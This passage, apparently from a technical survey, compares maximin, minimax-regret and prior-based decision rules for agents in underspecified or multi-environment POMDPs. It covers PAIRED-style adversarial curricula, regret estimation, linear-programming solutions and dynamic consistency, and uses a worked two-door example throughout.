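| Left | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Right | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Leave | 3 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 60% left, 40% leave | 7.2 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Under a uniform prior, "left" has an expected return of 5, compared with 3 for "leave" and 2 for "right", so the principle of insufficient reason selects "left". Maximin selects "leave", which guarantees 3. No mixture of policies can guarantee more, because at some values of $b$, such as 0.28, no policy has an expected return above 3.

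The mixture in the last row is the minimax regret policy, and no policy has a worst regret below its 2.8. When $b=0.3$, an agent that knew where the prize was would earn $4+6b=5.8$ on average, while the best uninformed policy earns 3. Every policy therefore has an average regret of at least 2.8 under this prior, so its worst regret must be at least 2.8 too. Among single actions, "left" has the smallest worst regret, which is 4.

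At $b=0.3$, "left", "leave" and every mixture of them tie at 3, so the maximin policy and the minimax-regret policy are both optimal for this prior. It is also least favorable for both rules: no prior makes the best achievable return lower or the best achievable expected regret higher. A solver given the reduced POMDP with $b=0.3$ could output either policy, or "always left", which can earn nothing, so finding the worst prior is not enough to find the policy that a worst-case rule selects.

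The rules are also sensitive to different details of how the problem is set up. As the two kinds of "random" maze showed, insufficient reason depends on how the designer lists the levels. Suppose the designer splits the level with the prize on the right into four levels that differ only in the shade of paint behind the right door, which the agent can't see. Now four levels out of five have the prize on the right, $b$ drops to 0.2, and "right" becomes the best choice. Copies of a level don't affect maximin or minimax regret. Minimax regret, however, depends on options that the agent never uses. For example, if the right door is nailed shut, the best achievable return with the prize on the right falls from 4 to 3, and the recommended mixture shifts from 60% "left" to 70%.

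Lanier and colleagues object that a regret-maximizing adversary picks the levels where better behaviour would increase the return most, which may not be the hardest levels. Their method, FARR, keeps maximin but penalizes the adversary for choosing a level on which no policy could achieve a return of at least $\lambda$. In a simple grid world and three simulated control tasks, their agent had a better worst-case return on the remaining levels than agents trained with the three rules above. FARR optimizes this worst-case return, so the result shows that the method works but not which rule a designer should use. The designer also has to choose $\lambda$. In the two-door example, any $\lambda$ up to 4 keeps both levels, and the agent leaves. A $\lambda$ above 4 and up to 10 discards the level with the prize on the right, and the agent opens the left door.

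### How PAIRED works

Computing regret requires the best achievable return on each level, which nobody knows for a large maze. PAIRED estimates it with a second agent. The agent that the designer cares about is the *protagonist*, the second agent is the *antagonist*, and an *adversary* builds the levels. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary sets the free parameters, for example by placing the objects in a maze.
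2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the resulting level several times. Both see only the usual observations.
3. The algorithm takes the antagonist's best return and subtracts the protagonist's average return. The difference is the estimated regret.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise the estimated regret, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

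The protagonist can't change the antagonist's return, so it can lower regret only by raising its own. Dennis and colleagues found that training both agents on the ordinary reward instead of regret produced more complex behaviour, probably because the other agent's varying return adds noise to the regret. But they trained the agents in their transfer tests on regret.

The scheme tends to produce a curriculum because the maze reward includes a bonus for speed. An agent that reaches the goal in $M$ steps, out of a maximum of $T$, receives a reward of $1-0.9M/T$. With $T=250$, the reward is 0.964 for a success after 10 steps and 0.64 after 100. If the antagonist solves a maze and the protagonist doesn't, the regret is larger when the maze is short. The adversary therefore does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, and once the protagonist learns to solve it, the adversary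 has to find a harder one.

### The equilibrium theorem

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist plays a minimax-regret policy if all three players are in a Nash equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist also cannot gain by changing their strategies together. The proof merges those two into a single player who picks a level and a policy for it. The result is a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so by the minimax theorem each side's equilibrium strategy gives it the best guarantee.

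At the two doors, the merged player puts the prize on the left and opens the left door with probability 0.3, and otherwise puts it on the right and opens the right door. The protagonist opens the left door with probability 0.6 and leaves with probability 0.4. Any mixture of these two actions would give it an expected return of 3 against this strategy, so the return gives it no reason to prefer 60/40. Other mixtures are worse only because the merged player would respond to them. If the protagonist always opened the left door, the merged player would always put the prize on the right, and the protagonist's regret would be 4.

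Without the condition on the pair, the protagonist can have high regret at equilibrium. Suppose the prize is always on the right, and the protagonist and the antagonist both always open the right door. Each earns 4, the most that this level offers. If the adversary alone moved the prize to the left, both agents would earn nothing, and the estimated regret would still be zero. No player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, although the protagonist's true regret with the prize on the left is 10. For equilibria without the condition, the paper proves only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

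In practice, three neural networks adjust to one another, and training may never reach an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues also tested two variants without a fixed antagonist, so that the adversary had no constant agent to coordinate with. Both did worse than the original, although they still beat domain randomization and minimax training on the hard mazes.

### The transfer tests

The main experiment trained agents on generated mazes and then tested them, with no further training, on mazes that people had designed. All the methods did well on simple layouts, but results on the two hardest layouts differed sharply:

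| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs, so 18% means nine successes. On a simulated hopping robot, Dennis and colleagues raised the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds. The minimax adversary then made the task impossible, and the agent's reward fell to zero and stayed there. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible, and its agent did better with unfamiliar masses and friction.

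This is good evidence that estimated regret is useful for building a curriculum. It's weaker evidence for minimax regret as a decision rule, because success on a few chosen mazes doesn't measure worst-case regret, and an agent that fails four times out of five on a solvable maze is far from the theorem's equilibrium.

In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined why PAIRED performs worse than its theory predicts. The adversary must make many choices in sequence before it receives any reward, and it often settles too early on a narrow range of designs. In a car-racing game, the first tracks exploited the protagonist's weaknesses so thoroughly that the protagonist never recovered. The adversary kept producing simple tracks because the antagonist could drive them and the protagonist couldn't. After five million training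 steps, the protagonist still failed on plain round tracks, although the antagonist had learned from the same data with the same algorithm. Rewarding varied behaviour and letting the protagonist imitate the antagonist both helped. With such changes, PAIRED matched or beat methods that select from randomly generated levels.

### Distributions that depend on the policy

Neither adversary draws levels from one fixed distribution, because its choices respond to the agent's current policy. Dennis and colleagues describe this with a function $\Lambda$ that assigns each policy $\pi$ its own distribution over levels, $\Lambda(\pi)$. The policy's score is its expected return under that distribution:

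$$V_\Lambda(\pi)=\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}\Lambda(\pi)(\theta)\,U_\theta(\pi).$$

For domain randomization, $\Lambda(\pi)$ is uniform for every $\pi$. For a minimax adversary, $\Lambda(\pi)$ puts all its weight on the level where $\pi$ does worst. The paper also constructs a $\Lambda$ for minimax regret. It starts from a baseline distribution for each policy, chosen so that all serious contenders have the same score. It then shifts weight towards or away from each policy's highest-regret level until the scores rank the policies by worst-case regret.

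One policy *totally dominates* another if its lowest return across all levels is higher than the other's highest. By Theorem 6 of the paper, a ranking of deterministic policies comes from some $\Lambda$ exactly when it places every policy below any policy that totally dominates it and treats two policies as equal if both earn the same fixed amount on every level.

The proof relies on the freedom to choose $\Lambda(\pi)$ separately for each policy, which can give $\pi$ any score between its lowest and highest return. One works up the ranking from the bottom and gives each policy a score slightly above the last. This gets stuck only if a policy's best return is too low, which happens when a policy ranked below it totally dominates it. (Ties need a slightly stronger condition than the one in the paper. A policy with returns of 0 and 1 can't score higher than one with returns of 1 and 2, yet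 the second doesn't totally dominate the first, because 1 is not greater than 1.)

A reduced POMDP is the special case in which $\Lambda(\pi)=\mu$ for every $\pi$, which rules out many rankings that a policy-dependent $\Lambda$ allows. Suppose $\pi_1$ has returns $(1,5)$ on two levels and $\pi_2$ has returns $(2,6)$. Every prior ranks $\pi_2$ higher because it is better on both levels. But if $\Lambda(\pi_1)$ puts all its weight on the second level and $\Lambda(\pi_2)$ puts all its weight on the first, $\pi_1$ scores 5 and $\pi_2$ scores 2, which reverses the order. Theorem 6 allows this because neither policy totally dominates the other.

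So the theorem covers almost every way of ranking policies, including some that nobody would defend. It also shows that $\Lambda(\pi)$ can be very unlike a belief, because it can change with the policy being evaluated. The probability that the prize is on the left shouldn't change because the agent is considering a different door.

During training, the next distribution over levels usually depends on the agent's record. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes it as depending on information such as the agent's past returns and the scores of earlier levels. The learner's data therefore shifts because the levels change as well as because its own policy changes.

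### A sure 75 or an average of 80

Dennis and colleagues argue for minimax regret with a theorem about tasks that have a clear notion of success. Suppose every achievable return is either a success, between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, or a failure, between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$, and that the gap $C=S_{\min}-F_{\max}$ is wider than either band. Suppose also that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. By Theorem 1, any minimax regret policy then does so too. The always-successful policy has regret below $C$ on every level, because its return is in the same band as the best policy's and each band is narrower than $C$. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has regret of at least $C$ there, so it cannot minimize the maximum regret.

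Maximin lacks this property. In the paper's example, one policy returns 0 on both of two levels, and another returns 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin picks the first policy to avoid the −1, although it never succeeds. For insufficient reason the paper uses a game with six policies and five levels, in which 75 or more is a success:

| Policy | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | $\theta_3$ | $\theta_4$ | $\theta_5$ | Largest regret |
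|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_A$ | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| $\pi_B$ | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $\pi_C$ | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $\pi_D$ | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $\pi_E$ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| $\pi_F$ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Equal mixture of $\pi_B$ to $\pi_F$ | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 |

The last row is not in the paper's table. Among the six deterministic policies, the minimax regret choice is $\pi_A$, which always succeeds. Under a uniform prior, the other five each have an expected return of 80, so they all rank above $\pi_A$ by the principle of insufficient reason. These five also average 80 on every level, so under any prior $\mu$ at least one of them has an expected return of 80 or more, which is higher than $\pi_A$'s. $\pi_A$ is therefore not optimal under any prior, and a solver for the reduced POMDP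 would never return it.

Allowing randomized policies changes which policy minimizes maximum regret. An agent that chooses among $\pi_B$ to $\pi_F$ with equal probability has an expected return of 80 on every level, so its regret is 20, which is lower than 25. No policy has a lower maximum regret, because under a uniform prior the best policy has an expected return of 80, while full knowledge would return 100. But this agent fails one time in five on each level, even though a policy that never fails was available.

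This doesn't contradict Theorem 1 as written. On $\theta_1$, a coin toss between $\pi_B$ and $\pi_C$ has an expected return of 50, which is in neither band, so the theorem's assumption no longer holds once randomization is allowed. But the equilibrium theorem depends on randomization. Whatever distribution the adversary used, a protagonist playing $\pi_A$ could gain by switching to one of the other five policies, so $\pi_A$ is not part of any equilibrium. The two theorems therefore describe different sets of policies. Mead and colleagues combine them into a single guarantee that, under the reward conditions, a student in equilibrium must be capable of solving every solvable level. In this game, that is true only if a student that fails a fifth of the time counts as capable.

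A weaker guarantee still holds. Let $R$ be the width of the wider band. The always-successful policy has regret at most $R$ on every level, so a minimax-regret policy does too. If the policy is the only source of randomness, a policy that fails a solvable level with probability $q$ has regret at least $qC$ on that level, so a minimax-regret policy fails any solvable level with probability at most $R/C$. In the game above, this bound is $25/75 = 1/3$, and the actual probability is $1/5$. If all successes give the same return and all failures give the same return, then $R=0$ and a minimax-regret policy never fails a solvable level.

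The paper's own mazes don't meet the conditions of Theorem 1, even for deterministic policies. The reward is 0 for a failure, 0.1 for the slowest success and nearly 1 for a very quick one. The range of rewards for success is therefore about nine times as wide as the gap between a failure and the slowest success.

### Regret that no policy can remove

The two T-shaped mazes described earlier look the same to the agent. Tossing a coin has a regret of 1 in each maze, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. Beukman and colleagues call such regret *irreducible*. It appears whenever the right action depends on $\theta$ and the agent has to act before its observations reveal enough about $\theta$.

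Irreducible regret is a problem for minimax regret because the rule depends only on the largest regret. Suppose the levels also include ordinary mazes, which the agent can tell apart from the T-shaped ones. The reward in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so the regret there never exceeds 0.9. A policy that tosses a coin in the T-mazes and stands still in every ordinary maze is therefore a minimax-regret policy, and by this rule it is as good as one that solves every ordinary maze.

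At equilibrium the adversary chooses the two T-mazes equally often, so the agent no longer trains on the levels where it could still improve. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

Their proposed rule, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*, refines the original in stages:

1. Solve the ordinary minimax-regret game. This gives a policy and an adversary that uses some of the levels.
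2. Fix the policy's behaviour for every history that can occur when it plays those levels.
3. Play the game again on the remaining levels, leaving the agent free to choose its behaviour only after other histories.
4. Repeat until every level has been used.

In the example, the first stage fixes what the agent does in the T-mazes, where finding the goal is a coin toss. The agent can tell ordinary mazes from T-mazes, so the next stage can teach it to solve ordinary mazes without changing what it does in the T-mazes. The paper proves that every stage keeps the original worst-case guarantee, and that the worst regret on the levels not yet used never rises from one stage to the next.

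The first adversary's distribution over levels works like a prior, but it gives probability zero to any history that can arise only in levels the adversary never uses, so it doesn't determine how the agent should act after such a history. The next adversary's distribution covers those histories. Beukman and colleagues prove that, after every history it can reach, the final policy behaves like one that maximizes expected return under a belief updated by Bayes' rule.

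Reapplying minimax regret after every observation would be a simpler repair, but it fails because the agent ignores how reliable its evidence is. In the paper's counterexample, an agent sees a signal that identifies the level correctly 99% of the time, then has to bet \$100 on which of two levels it is on. Following the signal earns \$98 on average on either level, for a regret of \$2. An agent that reapplies the rule after seeing the signal only considers that both levels are still possible, so it bets at random and its regret is \$100. A Bayesian agent avoids this problem because its updated belief reflects the strength of the evidence.

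### Testing the refinement

Beukman and colleagues compared their algorithm, ReMiDi, with *prioritized level replay* (PLR), which generates random levels, stores those with the highest regret and trains the agent on them. They used test problems in which they could calculate or closely estimate the true regret, so errors in estimating it couldn't explain the results.

The clearest of these is a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. On some levels the agent sees which lever is correct, and earns 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. On the rest it has to guess, and the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing at random gives an expected regret of about 19.7, while the regret on a visible level is never more than 2. Minimax regret only limits the largest regret, so an agent that guesses at random on the hidden levels can satisfy it even if it pulls a wrong lever on every visible level.

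PLR trained almost entirely on the hidden levels. Both agents did as well as possible there, succeeding about 1 time in 64. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agent got every level right, but PLR's did badly. Similarly, when half of the randomly generated mazes were T-mazes, PLR came to train almost only on those, and its agent solved fewer ordinary test mazes than ReMiDi's.

These tests were designed to contain irreducible regret, which the paper says has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that practical methods estimate regret so roughly that they don't concentrate on the levels with the highest regret, as the theory predicts they would. ReMiDi also needs to know which histories the earlier levels could have produced. It could need as many stages as there are levels, although the maze experiments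 used only four.

The refinement does not change the 60/40 mixture in the two-door problem. The agent sees nothing before it acts, so no history distinguishes the levels.

### Estimating regret

Many later methods estimate regret without a second agent. Two older estimates, still in common use, rely on the agent's *value function* $\hat V(s)$, its learned prediction of future return. *Positive value loss* averages the amounts by which the agent does better than it predicted, counting shortfalls as zero. *Maximum Monte Carlo* subtracts the agent's predictions from the highest return it has achieved on the level.

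Mead and colleagues argue that both estimates tend to miss hard levels, where an agent is more likely to do worse than it predicted and may never have had a good run. Their alternative, *maximised negative advantage*, starts from a lower bound. On a level without randomness, if $V$ is the true value function of the current policy, any run of that policy satisfies

$$\text{regret}\;\ge\;\max_{t}\Big[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^tV(s_t)\Big]-V(s_0).$$

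If the agent once reached a state with a higher expected return than the start state, then repeating the actions that led there and following its current policy afterward would beat its current average. A level therefore scores high when the agent reached a good position and then failed to use it. The bound can fail when a learned $\hat V$ replaces $V$, because an overly optimistic prediction may give an impossible level a high score. To guard against this, the method gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved.

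In mazes where the agent may need a key to open a locked door, PLR did very poorly with either of the older estimates and much better with the new one. A learned generator that used the new estimate did better still, by a wider margin in larger mazes, but training with it took about four times as long as with PLR.

Cho and colleagues estimate regret by adding a learned model's error in predicting the next state to positive value loss. They prove that this error puts an upper limit on the regret that comes from misjudging the level's dynamics. Because it is only an upper limit, a level with unpredictable but unimportant details can also get a high score. Their full method, which also favours levels that seem to help with others, solved 22% more test mazes than ACCEL, its closest predecessor, and took 6% more training time.

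*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by *learnability* instead of regret, favouring levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. Learnability is usually calculated as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. Mead and colleagues also tested a method based on this score, and it did poorly in the mazes with keys. They suggest that the final outcome of an episode may carry too little information when a task has several parts.

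All these scores can be positive on the T-mazes even when the agent has nothing left to learn there. The best an agent can do in them is toss a coin. Suppose it does so and correctly predicts an average return of 0. Half its runs go better than predicted, so its positive value loss stays above zero. Maximum Monte Carlo is also positive, because the agent's best run earned 1. Maximised negative advantage is positive whenever the agent guesses wrong. The agent's success rate is one half, which maximises $p(1-p)$, so learnability gives the T-mazes the highest possible score.

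## Multi-environment POMDPs: an adversary picks the hidden parameter

PAIRED has to train an adversary because nobody can list every maze. When there are only a few possible environments, a planner can compute the worst case instead. This can happen when experts disagree. Suppose three biologists each write a different POMDP for the same endangered bird population, and the reserve's manager has no reason to trust one over the others. The manager then needs one policy that does reasonably well under all three models.

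Bovy and colleagues use an example of this kind in their 2025 paper on *multi-environment POMDPs*, which are finite sets of POMDPs. The aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return across the set. A multi-environment POMDP amounts to a UPOMDP with a finite $\Theta$, a $\theta$ that stays fixed, and a maximin objective, since a UPOMDP has no objective of its own.

Some papers use the name *hidden-model POMDP*. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the environments differ in their transitions and rewards but share one observation function, and the goal is again the best worst-case performance. Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* gives the example of a robot that has to get past a rock whose location it doesn't know. With a known location, planning a route would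 be fairly easy, but the robot needs a single policy that works wherever the rock is.

### From environments to initial beliefs

The reduction produces one POMDP for each prior $\mu$. Bovy and colleagues combine these into a single *adversarial-belief POMDP*, which has a set $B$ of allowed initial beliefs instead of just one. The agent picks a policy, and an adversary who knows the policy picks the belief in $B$ that minimizes the agent's expected return.

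Theorem 2 of their paper converts any multi-environment POMDP into this form. The index of the environment joins the state, as $\theta$ did before, and $B$ contains every distribution over the environments. The theorem says that each policy has the same worst case in both models:

$$\min_{\mu}\sum_{\theta}\mu(\theta)\,U_\theta(\pi)=\min_{\theta}U_\theta(\pi).$$

This holds because an average can't be lower than the smallest value being averaged, and a prior with all its weight on the worst environment achieves that value. So an adversary who knows the policy gains nothing by randomizing.

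Theorem 3 gives the reverse reduction, starting from a single POMDP in which the adversary may choose any distribution over a set $Q$ of starting states. Each state $q$ in $Q$ gets its own environment, which begins in a dummy state and moves to $q$ on the first step. After that step, all the environments are identical, so a policy's worst environment is the one that leads to its worst starting state. Uncertainty about the starting state and uncertainty about the environment are therefore interchangeable when an adversary makes the choice.

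The differences between environments can also go into the observations and rewards. In Theorem 4, the state contains a running copy of every environment, and the index determines which copy produces the observations and rewards. All environments then have the same transitions, but the state space is larger, with $|S|^n$ states for $n$ environments.

A designer who partly knows the prior can use a smaller set $B$. In the door example, suppose the designer knows only that the prize is on the left with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Opening the left door then has an expected return of at least 4, which is more than the 3 for leaving. The designer can apply the tools above by treating each end of the interval as an environment with its own initial distribution, because a policy's expected return is linear in the prior and therefore reaches its minimum at one of the ends.

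### Two linear programs

To see how a planner finds the worst prior and the best policy, add a clue to the two doors. Before the agent moves, it receives a signal, "left" or "right", which is correct 80% of the time wherever the prize is. A deterministic plan now specifies one action for each signal, which makes nine plans. Six of them matter here:

| After "left" | After "right" | Return, prize left | Return, prize right | Lower of the two |
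|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open left | Open left | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Open left | Leave | 8.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Open left | Open right | 8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Leave | Open right | 2.4 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Open right | Open right | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Leave | Leave | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The other three plans are never better than following the signal, the plan in the third row.

A *linear program* is an optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear, and computers solve even large ones quickly. Bovy and colleagues use a pair of them. The adversary's program looks for the prior that makes the agent's best return as low as possible:

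$$\min_{\mu,\,v}\;v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\,U_\theta(\pi)\le v\;\text{ for every plan }\pi.$$

The agent's program looks for a probability $y(\pi)$ for each plan, such that the mixture guarantees as much as possible:

$$\max_{y,\,v}\;v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\pi y(\pi)\,U_\theta(\pi)\ge v\;\text{ for every level }\theta.$$

In both, the probabilities must be non-negative and add up to one. The programs are duals of each other, so their optimal values are equal:

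$$\max_\pi\min_\theta U_\theta(\pi)=\min_\mu\max_\pi\bar U_\mu(\pi).$$

The left side is the best value a policy can guarantee without a prior, and the right side is the value of an ordinary reduced POMDP under the least favorable prior.

For the doors with a signal, the adversary puts the prize on the left with probability $3/31$, or about 0.10. The agent follows the signal with probability $7/31$ and otherwise uses the plan in the fourth row, so after "right" it always opens the right door, and after "left" it opens the left door about 23% of the time and leaves otherwise. This guarantees about 3.66 on both levels. Without the signal, no policy could guarantee more than 3.

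For a fixed number of steps, an ordinary POMDP solver can supply the list of plans, since the α-vectors described earlier don't depend on the prior. An infinite horizon requires approximation. A standard method, *heuristic search value iteration* (HSVI), keeps upper and lower bounds on the best return and narrows the gap between them at one chosen initial belief, but the gap may still be wide at the belief an adversary would choose. Bovy and colleagues' version, AB-HSVI, therefore uses the adversary's program to find the worst belief for its current lower bound, runs a round of HSVI from that belief, and repeats until the gap at the current worst belief is small enough.

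### Minimax regret from the same programs

The same machinery can solve for minimax regret after one change to the rewards. Write $V^\star_\theta$ for the best achievable return on level $\theta$, and subtract it once, at the start of the episode. The dummy state in Theorem 2 is a convenient place to do this because its reward is otherwise zero and discounting hasn't begun. A policy's new return on $\theta$ is its old return minus $V^\star_\theta$, which is the negative of its regret. Hence

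$$\max_\pi\min_\theta\big[U_\theta(\pi)-V^\star_\theta\big]=-\min_\pi\max_\theta\big[V^\star_\theta-U_\theta(\pi)\big],$$

and a maximin policy for the altered problem is a minimax-regret policy for the original.

Under a fixed prior, the subtraction makes no difference to the choice of policy. The expected return becomes

$$\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\big[U_\theta(\pi)-V^\star_\theta\big]=\bar U_\mu(\pi)-\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)V^\star_\theta,$$

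and the last term is the same for every policy. But the constant differs between levels, so it changes which level is worst, and with it the adversary's choice.

In the door example the constants are 10 and 4. Without a signal, the altered problem gives back the mixture of 60% "left" and 40% "leave". With the signal, the two rules recommend quite different behaviour:

| | Maximin | Minimax regret |
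|---|---|---|
| After "left" | Open left 23%, leave 77% | Open left |
| After "right" | Open right | Open right 14%, leave 86% |
| Return, prize left | 3.66 | 8.51 |
| Return, prize right | 3.66 | 2.51 |
| Largest regret | 6.34 | 1.49 |
| Least favorable probability of "left" | 0.10 | 0.57 |

Without the signal, a prior of 0.3 happened to be least favorable for both rules. With the signal, maximin gives up nearly 5 when the prize is on the left to gain about 1.15 when it is on the right.

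The subtraction has two practical difficulties. First, computing $V^\star_\theta$ requires solving each level separately, although an exact solver that has listed all useful plans can read off the largest entry in each column. If the estimates are off by at most $\varepsilon$, so is the smallest worst-case regret. Second, the agent must not see the altered reward during the episode, because it could infer exactly where the prize is from a first reward of −10 instead of −4.

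Bovy and colleagues warn that maximin needs all the experts to measure reward on the same scale, since an expert who uses large numbers could bias the result. Regret removes only part of this problem. It stays the same if one biologist adds 100 to the return of every policy, because $V^\star_\theta$ also rises by 100, but it doubles if the biologist doubles every reward.

### Why the agent has to randomize

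An ordinary POMDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the worst-case problem may not. With the signal, the best deterministic plan guarantees 3.2, less than the 3.66 guaranteed by mixing.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* gives an example that shows why solving each environment separately and then mixing the solutions can fail. The agent takes one of four actions, $a$, $b$, $c$ or $d$, without knowing which of two states it starts in, and receives a reward of 0 or 1. Action $b$ is best from one starting state and $a$ is best from the other. Choosing between $a$ and $b$ with a fair coin guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. Choosing between $c$ and $d$ the same way guarantees 0.75, although neither is the best action from either state.

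A planner that considers one starting state at a time would never choose $c$ or $d$, because their value appears only when it considers both states together. For example, if the two states are equally likely, the expected rewards of $c$ and $d$ average at least 0.75, so at least one of them must have an expected reward of 0.75 or more.

The same paper proves that with $n$ environments, mixing $n$ deterministic policies is enough to reach any guarantee that some policy can reach. A slightly weaker bound follows from Carathéodory's theorem. Each policy's value vector is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and mixing policies averages their points. By the theorem, any average of points in this space is also an average of at most $n+1$ of them. The two-door example has two levels, and its solution mixes two plans.

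To use such a mixture, an agent has to remember which policy it drew. Bovy and colleagues (2026) find that too little memory can also make planning harder. They consider agents that observe nothing, so a plan is just a list of actions. If the agent has a clock and at least $n$ memory states, it can store which plan it drew, and finding a good worst-case policy is NP-complete. If the memory can be smaller than $n$, even by a small fixed proportion, the agent may no longer be able to coordinate its random choices across steps. The problem is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That decision problem defines the class $\exists\mathbb{R}$, which lies somewhere between NP and PSPACE.

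When the agent does receive observations, $n$ memory states aren't always enough to avoid this. The agent may have to use them to remember something it saw, which leaves no room to store the number of a plan.

### One belief for each environment

A belief in the reduced POMDP combines the probability of each environment with the probability of each state given that environment. Without a prior over the environments, the agent can still compute the state probabilities within each environment, but it can't compute how likely each environment is.

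*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* therefore replaces the belief with a *multi-belief*, a list of beliefs, one per environment. After every action and observation, the agent updates each belief by Bayes' rule, as if that belief's environment were the real one. If an observation is impossible in some environment, the agent rules that environment out.

A multi-belief does not record how likely the evidence was in each environment. In the door example, each environment has only one hidden state, so its entry always assigns that state probability 1. The signal can be wrong, so it rules out neither environment. The multi-belief is therefore the same before any signal, after "left" and after "right".

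### Re-solving after the signal

Suppose that the agent doesn't commit to a plan in advance, but waits for the signal and then applies maximin again to whatever is still possible. Step-by-step planning usually works this way, and it is harmless in an ordinary POMDP. An agent with a prior can recompute the best action at each step from its updated belief and do as well as if it had committed to the best plan in advance.

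It goes wrong here, as it did for minimax regret in Beukman and colleagues' betting example. Before the signal, the agent allows every prior from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule updates each one, but the resulting beliefs still cover the whole range. After "right", for example, a prior of 0.8 becomes a belief of 0.5, and a prior of 0.99 becomes about 0.96. The agent therefore faces the same problem as it did without a signal, and its maximin choice is to leave. It also leaves after "left", so it always gets 3.

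The plan the agent would have chosen in advance guarantees 3.66. Following the signal every time is also better than always leaving, since it returns 8 and 3.2, while always leaving returns 3 in both cases. Always leaving is therefore not the best policy under any prior, but the agent ends up with that policy when it correctly applies maximin after each signal.

Economists call an agent *dynamically consistent* if it never wants to abandon a plan it preferred at the start. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) studied agents that hold a set of priors, update each one by Bayes' rule and maximize their worst-case expected utility. They showed that such an agent is dynamically consistent if its set of priors is *rectangular*. Roughly, this means that any allowed forecast of the signal can be paired with any allowed belief after "left" and any allowed belief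 after "right".

The signal example isn't rectangular because the two beliefs depend on each other. A "left" signal multiplies the odds that the prize is on the left by 4, and a "right" signal divides them by 4, so the odds after "left" are 16 times the odds after "right" for any prior. Leaving is the best action only if the agent's belief is between 0.25 and 0.3, and no prior can put the belief in that range after both signals. An agent that re-solves after the signal ignores this dependence. It guards against a right-hand prize after one signal and a left-hand prize after the other, although the prize can't move.

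Adding the missing combinations would make the set rectangular. The agent would then be consistent, but only because the best guarantee would fall to 3 and the agent would plan to leave from the start.

A better remedy is to solve the problem once and keep to the plan. The agent can also start from the least favorable prior, a probability of $3/31$ that the prize is on the left, and update it when a signal arrives. A "right" signal lowers this belief to about 0.03, so the agent opens the right door for an expected return of 3.9. A "left" signal raises it to exactly 0.3, where opening the left door and leaving are equally good. The agent should then open the left door 23% of the time, but it can't work out that frequency from the belief alone, so it still needs the original plan.

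The planner can calculate step by step if it keeps whole value vectors instead of reducing each situation to one worst-case number. The faster algorithm in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* does this, working backward from the last step. It lists the achievable vectors and removes any that another matches or beats in every environment. After either signal, it would keep all three door actions, because none is at least as good as another on both levels. It would then combine them into the nine plans and discard four, including "always leave". It chooses a mixture with a high worst case only once it reaches the start.

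### When the adversary may choose again

Always leaving would give the best guarantee, 3, if somebody could move the prize after seeing the signal. *Robust POMDPs* often make this assumption. In Takayuki Osogami's *Robust partially observable Markov decision process* (2015), the planner knows only that the parameters lie in a given region and wants the best worst-case return. Osogami proves that this return is a convex function of the belief, as the best return is in an ordinary POMDP, and uses this to compute a policy by value iteration.

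In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) ask when the adversary, usually called *nature*, must commit to its choice. Their example is a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, so nature chooses once. Wind can change at every step, so nature may choose again. An intermediate case is a town that tries out different places for its no-fly-zone monitors before settling on one.

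For a fully observed MDP, the distinction often doesn't matter. As Suilen notes in a seminar talk, Garud Iyengar proved in 2005 that if nature can set the transition probabilities for each state and action independently, it does as well with one fixed choice as with a choice that changes over time. Researchers on robust MDPs call this independence $(s,a)$-rectangularity. An agent that sees the state needs no memory, so nature faces the same situation each time the agent takes a given action in a given state, and gains nothing by changing its choice.

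A partially observing agent needs memory, and nature can exploit what has happened so far. Bovy and colleagues construct a small POMDP in which the agent can guarantee $66\tfrac23$ if nature must choose once but only $65\tfrac12$ if it may choose again. The transition probabilities in their example are independent across states and actions, so Iyengar's condition holds, but it doesn't make the two values equal. That condition concerns the hidden states, while Epstein and Schneider's concerns what the agent has observed.

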